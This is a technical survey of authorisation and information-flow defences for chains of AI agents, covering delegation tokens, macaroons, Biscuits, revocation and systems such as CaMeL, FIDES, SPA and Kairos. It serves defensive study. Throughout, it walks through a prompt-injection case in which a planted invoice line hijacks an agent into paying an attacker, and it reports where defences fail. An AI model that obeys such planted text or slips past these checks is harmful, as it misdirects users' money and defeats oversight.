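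The first version of the draft contains a mistake in its test for continuity. Records run from newest to oldest, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, the record "B to C" comes before "A to B". The test requires the delegating agent in the older record to match the receiving agent in the newer one, which compares A with C. It should compare the older record's recipient with the newer record's delegating agent, which are both B. The mistake is easy to correct, but a service that implemented the text literally would refuse valid requests.

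Detailed records also make tokens larger. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per hop, so five hops could add as much as 5 kilobytes to a token, while many proxies accept only 8 kilobytes of headers by default. They suggest storing the chain at the issuer and putting a reference in the token, but retrieving the chain then requires another call. For chains that cross organisations, they also allow the receiving issuer to re-sign the earlier records with its own key. This simplifies verification, but the service again depends on the last issuer to have preserved the history.

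Most of these designs require agents to contact an issuer at every hop. In *draft-li-oauth-delegated-authorization*, the issuer signs only the first token and ties it to an agent's key. That agent can then use its key to sign a more restricted token for the next agent. The final service checks every token in the sequence and a fresh signature from the last agent. The next section covers other formats that narrow authority in this way.

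### One token for the whole transaction

Transaction tokens extend the idea behind the user tickets in Google's *BeyondProd*. A central service signs a short-lived token that identifies the transaction and its purpose as well as the user, and the services that pass it along can't change those details. The transaction identifier lets each service tell Alice's request from Bob's, which the nested "act" fields alone do not. These tokens work only within one organisation or group of systems that trust the same service, so the payments agent would still need a different token for the bank.

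A proposed extension for agents names the agent in the actor field and the principal in the subject field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes the same structure for transaction tokens, access tokens and the tokens that organisations exchange with one another. Without a shared structure, a firm might lose track of an agent when converting one type of token to another. The profile leaves it to each deployment whether a particular agent may act for a particular person.

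| Mechanism | Who signs | What the signature covers | What a verifier needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "act" fields | The issuer | The whole token, including names copied from earlier tokens | The issuer's public key | Published standard |
| "may_act" | The issuer of the subject token | Who may act next | The issuer's public key and a policy of enforcing the field | Optional part of the same standard |
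| Actor receipts | The issuer that adds the hop | One hop | The public key of each issuer involved | Individual draft from April 2026 |
| Actor proofs | Each agent | One hop and its link to the previous one | Each agent's public key | Individual draft, valid until 5 January 2027 |
| Actor-chain profiles | The issuer, and also the agents in the verified profiles | The disclosed part of the chain | The issuer's public key, and the agents' keys for verified profiles | Individual draft; version 01 expires on 17 December 2026 |
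| Delegation-chain records | The issuer, and preferably the delegating agent | Both agents, the time, and any scope, policy or summary | The issuers' public keys, and the agents' keys if they sign | Individual draft; version 00 expires on 8 December 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | The firm's transaction-token service | The transaction, the user and the purpose | That service's public key | Not yet a published standard in April 2026; the extension for agents is a separate draft |

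Commercial support is also at an early stage. Duende Software, which sells software for running an issuer, discusses identity chaining in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). Liu and colleagues use this related IETF method to carry a user's identity between organisations. Duende told customers in August that they could build identity chaining themselves through the product's extension points, but did not commit to formally supporting it.

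### A hijacked agent makes genuine entries

None of these mechanisms would stop the false payment from Alice's firm. A "may_act" field would list the payments agent, because it is the right agent for the job. The hijacked invoice agent still has its own private key, so its proof would be genuine. The issuer's receipts would be accurate too, since every handover they describe took place. A transaction token would correctly record that Alice had asked to pay her supplier, but she didn't know the account number when she asked.

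Liu and colleagues' threat model includes a malicious agent that tries to delegate more authority than it has, and one that later denies having delegated. The invoice agent does neither, since it delegates a task within its authority to the agent that normally handles that task, and openly signs the record.

The optional fields don't help much either, because the delegating agent proposes their contents. The invoice agent could describe the task as paying the supplier's latest invoice, which is what Alice wanted. It could also attach a policy that permits payment only to the attacker's account. That policy is narrower than permission to pay any supplier, so it would pass a check that authority never expands along the chain.

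An investigator could use an accurate delegation chain to find the invoice agent, but the chain would not necessarily identify the document the agent had read. The same is true of the audit log that Kasselman and colleagues require.

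## Narrowing and withdrawing authority along the chain

An accurate record of who delegated to whom does not limit what those agents can do. Alice could set a limit by giving her assistant a token that permits one payment of at most 5,000 to an approved supplier before midnight. Under the rule of attenuation, each agent may pass on no more authority than it received. The hijacked invoice agent can still request a false payment, but the bank will refuse any request that breaks the token's limits.

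Tokens like this are capabilities, the remedy Hardy preferred after the incident with the billing file. A service that controls access by identity authenticates the caller and looks up what that caller may do. A capability contains its holder's permissions, and the service checks that it is genuine and covers the request. An agent can therefore give a narrower token to a helper the bank has no record of, without anyone editing the bank's access list.

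### How a macaroon adds a restriction

A macaroon is a capability that any holder can narrow without contacting its issuer. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues built macaroons from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but it is infeasible to recover the key from the code.

Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for the firm's account. It chooses an identifier, id, and uses its secret key K to compute

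s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

Alice's software then adds three restrictions, known as caveats. Each code becomes the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 5,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payee is an approved supplier")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before midnight")

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the text of the caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. When an agent sends the macaroon to the bank with a payment request, the bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

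The assistant can narrow the macaroon further by computing s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "amount ≤ 1,500") and passing on s₄ in place of s₃. The invoice agent can't remove this caveat because it would need s₃, which it can't compute from s₄. It also can't raise the original 5,000 limit, because every later code depends on the text of that caveat. It could add a caveat such as "amount ≤ 50,000", but the bank enforces every caveat, so the lowest limit still applies.

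Narrowing creates a new token and leaves the old one valid. The assistant still has the macaroon that ends in s₃, so the limit of 1,500 restricts the invoice agent but has no effect if the attacker hijacks the assistant.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. Alice's software could require the firm's supplier register to confirm the payee, and include a fresh key that only the register and the bank can decrypt. The register uses that key to make a second macaroon as its proof. It can add caveats to the proof, such as one that makes the bank refuse to pay any account except the one on file for the supplier Alice named. Before sending the proof, the agent's software ties it to the original macaroon so a dishonest recipient can't reuse it with a different one.

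The main drawback is that the bank needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can also forge one. This is no problem when a service checks its own tokens, but it makes macaroons poorly suited to chains in which several organisations must check the same token.

### How a Biscuit adds a signed block

Biscuit, an open-source format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures instead. The Biscuit maintainers' notes, reposted on RustRepo, explain how a token grows:

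1. Alice's firm writes a first block with the authority it grants. It generates a temporary key pair, signs the block together with the temporary public key, and sends the temporary private key along with the token.
2. An agent that wants to narrow the token writes a block of extra conditions and generates another temporary key pair. It signs the new block and the new public key with the private key that came with the token.
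3. The agent replaces that private key with the new one and passes the token on.
4. The bank checks the first block with the firm's public key. It then uses the temporary public key in each block to check the signature on the next.

The next agent can't swap the added block for a looser one, because the token no longer contains the private key needed to do so. It can add another block, but the bank allows only actions that meet the conditions in every block. A holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks.

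The bank can check a Biscuit without being able to issue one, which suits a chain that crosses organisations. However, the temporary keys don't identify anyone, so a block shows only that some holder narrowed the token. A firm that wants to know which agent did so has to record that separately.

### What a hijacked invoice agent can still do

Suppose the genuine invoice is for 1,200 and the token limits the amount and the time as before. What the bank would allow depends on how Alice's software specifies the payee.

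| Request from the hijacked agent | One account, fixed in advance | Any approved supplier | Payee left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,200 to the attacker | No | No | Yes |
| Pay 1,200 to a different approved supplier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay the right supplier 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay 40,000 | No | No | No |
| Pay after midnight | No | No | No |

If the payment can go only to a fixed account, the worst outcome is an overpayment of 3,800 to a supplier the firm knows and can ask for a refund. But the account number has to come from somewhere other than the invoice, or the restriction could limit payment to the attacker's account.

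Limiting payments to approved suppliers works only if the bank checks the account number against a list of approved accounts, since the attacker can put a supplier's name on a payment to any account. Alice's agents must also be unable to add accounts to the list themselves.

A caveat alone can't enforce the limit of one payment, because an agent can copy a token and present it again. The bank also has to record each token's use. Otherwise the agent could make ten payments of 5,000 before midnight. The same problem arises if the invoice agent gives each of two helpers a token for 5,000. Neither token exceeds the original, but together they permit 10,000.

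Attenuation limits the damage from a hijack but does not prevent or detect one. Suppose the firm's account holds 200,000, the attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the invoice agent on a given day, and a hijack costs the firm everything the token permits. The expected loss is 2,000 a day with an unrestricted token. With a token that allows one payment of up to 5,000 to any payee, it falls to 50, but the chance of a hijack is still 1%. A request for 40,000 would be refused, which might reveal the hijack, but a request for 1,200 would be accepted and give the bank no reason to investigate.

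### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) combines capability tokens with identities for the agents that handle them. Its Agent Identity Protocol has two token forms. The compact form covers a single hop and is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. The chained form is a Biscuit, to which each delegating agent adds a block listing its own identity, the recipient, the narrower limits and the purpose of the delegation.

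In Prakash's example, a person's system gives an orchestrator permission to search and send email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and a 30-minute expiry. The orchestrator adds a block that limits a research agent to searching, with a budget of 100 cents. The search service checks the signatures and limits before it returns results. The research agent can then add a completion block with the cost and a digest of its result. This block is only the agent's own account of its work unless the orchestrator or an outside party also signs it.

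The protocol adds little overhead. Prakash's faster implementation checks a compact token in about 0.05 milliseconds. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token, so a token with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.7 seconds, less than 0.1 per cent. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so these figures exclude network delays.

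Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Repeating each attack adds little evidence, because a fixed rule that rejects an expired token once will reject it every time. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. They didn't stop agents from delegating too many times or leaving the purpose blank, because ordinary JWTs have no rules against either.

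None of the attacks involved an agent misusing authority it had legitimately received, and Prakash places such misuse outside the protocol's scope. The purpose field wouldn't expose the false payment, because the hijacked agent writes that field. The budget sets a ceiling for each token but doesn't keep a running balance, so the software that runs the agents has to track total spending.

### Narrowing OAuth tokens

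Many firms already use OAuth and may not want to adopt a separate format. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a way to narrow OAuth tokens at each hop without contacting the issuer. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft addressed to the IETF's WIMSE working group.

Each token lists permitted actions and constraints on them. For Alice's payment, the constraint type "max" could limit the amount to 5,000, and "one_of" could list the approved accounts. A child token must repeat every constraint in its parent, with the same limit or a tighter one. A missing constraint would mean no limit, so the service rejects a child that leaves one out. It also refuses an action if it doesn't recognise the type of a constraint on it.

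A child token includes a digest of its parent, so an agent can't attach it to a different parent with broader authority. The service receives the whole chain and checks every signature, digest, expiry time and set of constraints. It also checks that the presenting agent holds the right private key. Unlike nested "act" fields, which only record earlier actors, these checks affect whether the service allows the request.

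The first version of the draft requires a trusted root key to sign the first token, but its list of checks doesn't specify which key must sign the later ones. It should be the key of the agent that holds the parent token. Without that rule, someone who had copied a parent token but not the holder's private key might be able to write a child token for their own key.

Asor also argues that narrowing protects against confused deputies, because prompt injection can't give an agent authority that its parent lacked. That is true, but it would not help Alice if her token did not restrict the payee, because the false payment would then fall within the authority she had delegated.

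In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose similar "Delegation Capability Tokens", based on macaroons or Biscuits. A token could, for example, narrow general access to Google Drive to read access for a single folder, and each further agent could add restrictions. They did not implement the proposal.

### Limits on combinations of actions

An agent can do harm by combining actions that are each harmless alone. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can email the files to an attacker. *Bounded Agents* describes a system that also restricts such combinations. A gateway outside the model checks every action and keeps a history of the session that all the agents in the chain share.

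An agent's scope in this system has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not make. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and has to obey the prohibitions from both.

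One of the two guarantees the paper proves is that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it. This holds only if the gateway rates the potential damage to each resource consistently and carries forward the part of the damage budget that earlier agents have used. An agent's reach can still stay the same from hop to hop, so a firm that defines broad roles may get little narrowing.

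The other guarantee is that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It assumes that every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions, and that the firm has prohibited a required pair for each outcome. The gateway must also check actions one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read a file while another sends an email, and neither check would detect the other action. Rules can also cover longer sequences.

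In tests, the system's protection depended heavily on a complete list. On InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When the researcher removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of 510 other attacks got through, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

Another test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The researcher inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model. Without the system, attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting. The system blocked all of them. It also reduced the success rate of attacks that manipulated records from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded,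 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task.

These protections also blocked some legitimate work. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve certain blocked actions. In banking, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

A ban on reading an outside document and then sending money would also block Alice's genuine payments, as Abadi and Fournet's history rule would. *Bounded Agents* lets a declared task lift a ban on a pair of actions, and Alice's task would need to lift this one. The system would then have to check the account number, which it deliberately leaves to other tools. An attacker can also evade the history check by splitting the reading and the sending across two sessions.

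### What agent frameworks enforce by default

Firms that build agents with common frameworks may have none of these limits unless they add them. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security software, checked four widely used systems against eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each hop, withdrawing it, and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

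The fourth system was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification limits each token to a particular server and supports short lifetimes, but it does not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Real servers often fall short even of this specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. Researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

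None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling authorisation, and firms can add their own checks, so the comparison describes what developers get by default. To measure the difference such checks could make, Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the original broad token, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed token from their own server. The lower average mostly reflects the small tasks in the simulation, as they acknowledge, and Alice's attacker needs only one action.

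### Tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance

Somebody has to choose the limits in all of these designs, but people usually give agents a goal in ordinary language. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* identifies this as a basic difficulty, because an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. Whoever sets the limits may block steps the work requires or grant extra authority that an attacker could use.

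One approach is to have software infer the limits from the request. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains a model to match ordinary-language requests to permissions, then uses macaroons to narrow those permissions as one agent delegates to another. The inference can happen before any agent opens an outside document, so instructions planted in the document can't influence it. But if the model infers too broad a scope, the cryptography will enforce that scope as reliably as it would a correct one.

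Other systems, such as MiniScope, select a set of permissions that covers the agent's proposed plan. This can fit the permissions more closely to the task, but the agent may revise its plan after reading something the attacker wrote. Progent therefore lets changes that narrow an agent's permissions take effect automatically but requires approval for changes that expand them. Approval helps only if the person giving it can recognise a bad request. Alice might well approve a new account number if the request said that her supplier had changed banks.

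*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests changing the task instead. An agent would delegate a piece of work only if somebody could verify the result precisely, and would otherwise divide it into smaller pieces. Alice's assistant could delegate reading the invoice, check the account number against the supplier register, and only then issue a token for that payment. A new supplier would need a different check, because the register would have no account number for it.

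The objection is strongest when the missing detail is the one the attacker wants to change, such as the account number on an invoice. Alice can still set other limits before anyone opens the invoice, because she already knows that the task needs no access to payroll, should cost less than 5,000 and should finish today.

### Expiry and revocation lists

Once the firm discovers that the invoice agent has been acting for an attacker, it will want to withdraw the agent's authority. The simplest method is to issue short-lived tokens. Prakash relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system for a later version. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens that agents use to act. Very short lifetimes create more work for the issuer and can interrupt a long task.

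A firm can withdraw a longer-lived token by marking it as revoked on a shared list. Services keep a copy of the list so that they don't have to contact the issuer for every request. A service may therefore accept a revoked token until it updates its copy or the token expires, whichever comes first. If services update their copies every ten minutes, a revoked token that lasts only five minutes may expire before the next update.

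Birgisson and colleagues describe another option, a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. This can reduce the delay to seconds, but agents can't act if that service is unavailable.

Biscuit gives every block in a token a revocation identifier. A narrowed token keeps all the earlier blocks, so a service that refuses a revoked block also refuses every token derived from it, including ones the issuer never knew about. The firm still has to maintain and distribute the list of revoked identifiers itself.

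### Revoking one delegation

Suppose the firm authorises Alice's assistant and Bob's assistant, and both delegate to the same payments agent, which delegates to a currency agent. If Alice's assistant withdraws its delegation, the payments agent should still be able to work for Bob. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) sets out how to decide which agents should lose their authority.

They treat the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow, or edge, from each delegator to each recipient. Write reach(G) for the agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point. Revoking an edge e should remove authority from

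T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

that is, every agent that was reachable before and is not reachable afterwards. In the example, revoking the edge from Alice's assistant to the payments agent removes nobody, because the path through Bob's assistant remains.

Simpler rules can cut off too many agents or too few. A rule that cuts off the recipient and everyone below it would stop the payments and currency agents from working for Bob. A rule that operates only within one organisation could miss an agent elsewhere whose authority came entirely through the revoked edge. In tests on workflows built with LangGraph, the first rule wrongly cut off a shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another source of authority. The second missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed an organisational boundary. Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input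 20 times each to get these counts, which test the method but don't show how common such cases are.

A system that revokes several edges at once must calculate their combined effect. If both assistants withdraw, the payments and currency agents should lose their authority. A system that checked each withdrawal separately against the original graph would find an alternative path both times and leave both agents with their authority. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

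The rule works better when plans change than when an agent is hijacked. If the payments agent has been hijacked, the firm should revoke the agent itself, because leaving it active for Bob would expose him too. Liu, Yu and Jiang agree that revoking a whole agent is appropriate when its key has been compromised. They assume that any surviving path keeps an agent authorised. Alice would need a stricter rule, so that Bob's delegation doesn't let the payments agent keep spending under her authority. The method determines who should lose authority, but it doesn't notify the services that need to know.

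### Authority already passed on and actions already taken

The firm may also learn of a compromise after an agent has passed its authority on. An agent can make a narrower copy of a macaroon or Biscuit token without contacting the issuer, so the firm may not know how many copies exist or who holds them. Revoking the original token stops the derived ones only at services that check whether the original has been revoked.

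*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a sub-agent can continue working after its parent changes the plan, and can keep a saved result after losing permission to read the source. The firm therefore has to stop the running agents and find their saved data, as well as revoke their tokens.

Delays are particularly risky for payments. If the invoice agent schedules a payment at 11:50 for the next morning, a bank that checks the token only when it accepts the request will send the money even if Alice revokes the token overnight. The bank should check again just before it pays. For the same reason, it should be clear whether a "before midnight" deadline applies to the request or to the payment.

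Retries can cause a second loss. If the connection fails before the bank confirms a payment, the agent may not know whether it went through and may send the request again. A unique number for each payment lets the bank recognise the repeat. Revocation can't recover money that has already left the account, so the firm would have to ask the bank to recall the payment, and the attacker may have moved the money by then.

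## Tracking where an instruction came from

Even a narrow, short-lived token lets a hijacked agent make any payment that Alice's own task might need. The payments agent could judge the request better if it knew that the account number came from a document and not from Alice. Software can pass this information along the chain, and can track the value exactly while ordinary programs handle it. Once a language model has mixed the value with other text, the software has to either treat the output as if it came from the least trusted input or estimate where it came from. When the information crosses to another organisation, the receiver has to rely on the sender's claim about the origin.

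### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s that attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as programs combine the data. For Alice's problem the relevant label is an integrity label, which records how far to trust the sources that influenced the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). If a program computes z from x and y, then

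label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two. Trusted data combined with trusted data stays trusted, and anything combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted. Mathematicians call a set of labels with an ordering and a combining rule like this a lattice.

A label can also hold more detail, such as the set of everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data then merges the sets, so a payment request based on Alice's message and the supplier's invoice would have the label {Alice, supplier}.

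The labels matter when an agent is about to take a consequential action, such as sending money. Under the strictest rule Costa and colleagues describe, software outside the model allows the action only if the decision to take it and all its details are trusted. A looser rule might require an email's recipient to be trusted but let its text come from the web. Abadi and Fournet's history-based access control also restricts a program after it has dealt with something untrusted. Labels are more precise, because data that the untrusted source did not influence stays trusted.

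### The payment with its labels

In Alice's chain, the labels would develop as follows.

| Step | What it draws on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks her assistant to pay the latest invoice | Alice | Trusted |
| The assistant asks the invoice agent to read it | Alice's request | Trusted |
| The invoice agent opens the document | The supplier's document, with the planted line | Untrusted |
| The invoice agent sends an amount and an account number | The request and the document | Untrusted |
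| The payments agent prepares the call to the bank | The invoice agent's message | Untrusted |

The check before the last step blocks the payment, so the attacker gets nothing. But, like the history rule, it would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because the labels would be the same. Alice meant the invoice to determine the payee, though she hadn't read it, and the labels correctly record that it did.

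A firm can relax the rule so that only the decision to pay must come from a trusted source and the account number can come from anywhere. Alice did decide to pay, so both the genuine payment and the false one now go through. A label that only marks data as trusted or untrusted cannot distinguish the two payments, because the account number comes from the same document in both cases.

Labels work much better for Sam, whose task needs no payment. The strict rule would stop the wire transfer but still let her assistant read and draft.

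### One untrusted email in the context

When an accounting program copies a number from one field to another, the number's source is easy to trace. A language model's output is harder to trace because any text in its input might influence any word it writes. The only safe approach is to give everything the model writes the label of the least trusted thing it has read. After the model reads one untrusted email, even a step that Alice dictated word for word is labeled untrusted.

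*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls this "label explosion" and treats tracking labels through language models as an open problem. It suggests researching ways to estimate influence instead, for example by removing one input and measuring whether the model's actions change, or by examining the model's internal workings. But these estimates can be wrong, and an attacker could look for text that steers the model without the estimate detecting its influence.

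Another method, which Costa and colleagues cite, identifies the messages that a response depends on and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs to carry only their labels. This would keep the invoice's label off the step that Alice dictated, but not off the payment, which depends on the invoice.

Most working systems avoid the difficulty by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

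### Plans made before anyone opens the invoice

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values to that program. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

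For Alice, the program might be:

```
invoice = find_latest_invoice(supplier)
details = quarantined_model("extract amount and account", invoice)
pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

The planted line can't add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before anyone opened the invoice, but it can still change `details.account`. Girrens and Wang point out that this kind of attack doesn't need an instruction, since a forged account number in the usual place has the same effect. A policy on `pay` could require the account to come from a trusted source, which brings back the hard case.

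FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model see more. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unopened. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

A third option is to ask an isolated model a question with a restricted answer, as *L3M* does with bug reports. FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, so a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email is labelled "untrusted, one bit". A firm may decide that one bit is too little to carry an attack and let the planner act on it, for example by creating a calendar entry if an email contains a meeting request. Unlike CaMeL, whose program is complete before the first email arrives, FIDES lets the planner choose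 its next step after seeing the answer.

### An invoice saved on Monday and paid on Tuesday

Many agents keep notes from one request to the next, so a line planted in those notes during one request can affect a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and stores its details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent loads its notes into the planner's input, Monday's untrusted text becomes part of Tuesday's instructions.

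Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the stored item, such as "details of the Acme invoice", and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software then works through the plan and calculates every label before anything runs. The account number keeps its "untrusted" label from Monday when the plan retrieves it. Asking a model to summarise the invoice first doesn't remove the label, because a summary of untrusted text is also untrusted.

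SPA also covers cases where untrusted data affects only whether a step runs. Suppose the plan pays a fixed, trusted account, but only if the invoice contains the word "urgent". Every detail of the payment is trusted, yet whoever wrote the invoice decides whether the payment happens. SPA therefore treats every step inside such a branch as untrusted.

### Programs that have to pass a type check

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system, ELBA, in which an agent must express everything it does as a program in Haskell. Haskell has strict types, which are categories that determine how a program may use a value. ELBA checks each program before running it, and if the check fails, the model has to try again.

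The simplest example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Only the function that fetches records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and only trusted entries can go into the output file. The agent can sort and filter entries, but it can't make one up. In 100 tasks, 19 of 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with none of 925 from ELBA.

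Alice's firm could use the same idea for payments. It would define a type for registered accounts, make a lookup in the supplier register the only way to create a value of that type, and write a payment function that accepts nothing else. A program that tried to pay an account number copied from an invoice would fail the type check, whatever led the model to write it.

For more general tracking, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label for each computation. When a model reads from a source, its privileges drop to those of the source. A sub-agent in ELBA can still use any tool suitable for its reduced privileges, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools.

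### Checks at the edge of the machine

CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and ELBA all require developers to rebuild the agent, but *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) works with the existing one. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and inspects every file change and network request leaving the virtual machine, so a script the agent writes for itself goes through the same checks as its official tools.

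Kairos can't track how the model used what it read, so it infers where each outgoing value came from by comparing it with a list of values from trusted sources, including the user's request. A value counts as trusted if it matches one on the list, ignoring capitalization and spaces. This method can miss a trusted date that the agent has reformatted, or accept an attacker's value that happens to be identical to a trusted one.

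Kairos refuses an action that breaks an explicit rule. It releases an action if the values that control it are trusted and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It holds any other action while the agent carries on, and a separate model or a person decides later whether to release it. Waiting can expose an attack. In one example, a coding agent follows a web guide and installs a script, and Kairos holds the change. When the script then tries to send out a private key, the reviewing model or person has good reason to discard the change.

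A false payment would give the judge no such evidence, because nothing later in the task shows that the account belongs to an attacker. The judge would have Alice's request, the proposed payment and a note that the account number came from the invoice. Because Alice had asked for that invoice to be paid, the judge could reasonably approve the payment.

### The price in completed tasks

Researchers tested all five systems on AgentDojo, which *Bounded Agents* also used, or on tasks derived from it.

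| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Hempel and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 0.2% | 82.7%, 38.0% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks, none | 70–99%, 41–59%, depending on the type of task |
| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.4%, 0.0% | 53.0%, 29.0% |
| SPA | Multi-request version of AgentDojo, same model | 0.3%, 0.2% | 62.5%, 35.3% |
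| ELBA | AgentDojo's Slack tasks with forced hijacks, four 2026 models | 16–42%, none | 67–76%, 40–48% |
| Kairos | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. "Without the defence" means an ordinary agent for CaMeL, FIDES and Kairos, but for SPA and ELBA it means the same system with its label checks switched off. ELBA's completion figures also come from runs under attack, while the others come from runs with no attack.

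The zero for FIDES results partly from how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A firm has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also say that their test policies don't check the details of an action. Such a policy would let an agent pass a forged account number from an invoice to the bank without reading it.

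Many of the tasks that FIDES failed resemble Alice's. Costa and colleagues found that the banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. Opening the file makes the planner's context untrusted, which blocks the transfer. By their count, in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

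SPA's planner never reads untrusted text, and this alone stopped nearly every attack. With label checks off, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, all in one banking task that Costa and colleagues list among those where a file leads to a transfer. The checks stopped those four but also prevented almost half the legitimate work. Girrens and Wang regard this loss as inherent in strict enforcement. They also concede that their attacks hardly tested delayed injection. When they let later planners read the stored text in full, with the checks off, still only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

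Zhou and colleagues found that current models resisted all 105 standard attacks on the Slack tasks without any policy, so they simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's instructions. Over seven runs of the 105 attacks, ELBA's label checks held in all 735 cases for each of the four models. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate against a resistant model, because it doesn't depend on the model's resistance. Without an attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6.

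Kairos appears to avoid the trade-off, but it relies on another model to judge what its fixed policy can't approve. When Hempel and colleagues turned this judge off and refused all such cases, the share of completed tasks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's figure. Relying on the judge did not measurably reduce security against standard AgentDojo attacks. When the agent used an older model and the attacker rewrote its text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Those attacks were on tasks in which the user delegates authority to a document.

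### Labels on messages between agents

FIDES labels the user's message as trusted by default, which is reasonable when a person types it. In a chain, the message that starts the payments agent's work comes from the invoice agent. If developers kept the default, the untrusted account number would become trusted just by reaching the payments agent.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for groups of agents, prevents this kind of reset. It represents the whole job as a graph of tasks, messages and tool calls. Whenever one agent delegates to another, sends it a message or summarises something for it, software copies the labels along that connection. The labels aren't part of the text, so they survive a paraphrase that removes every sign of the original injection.

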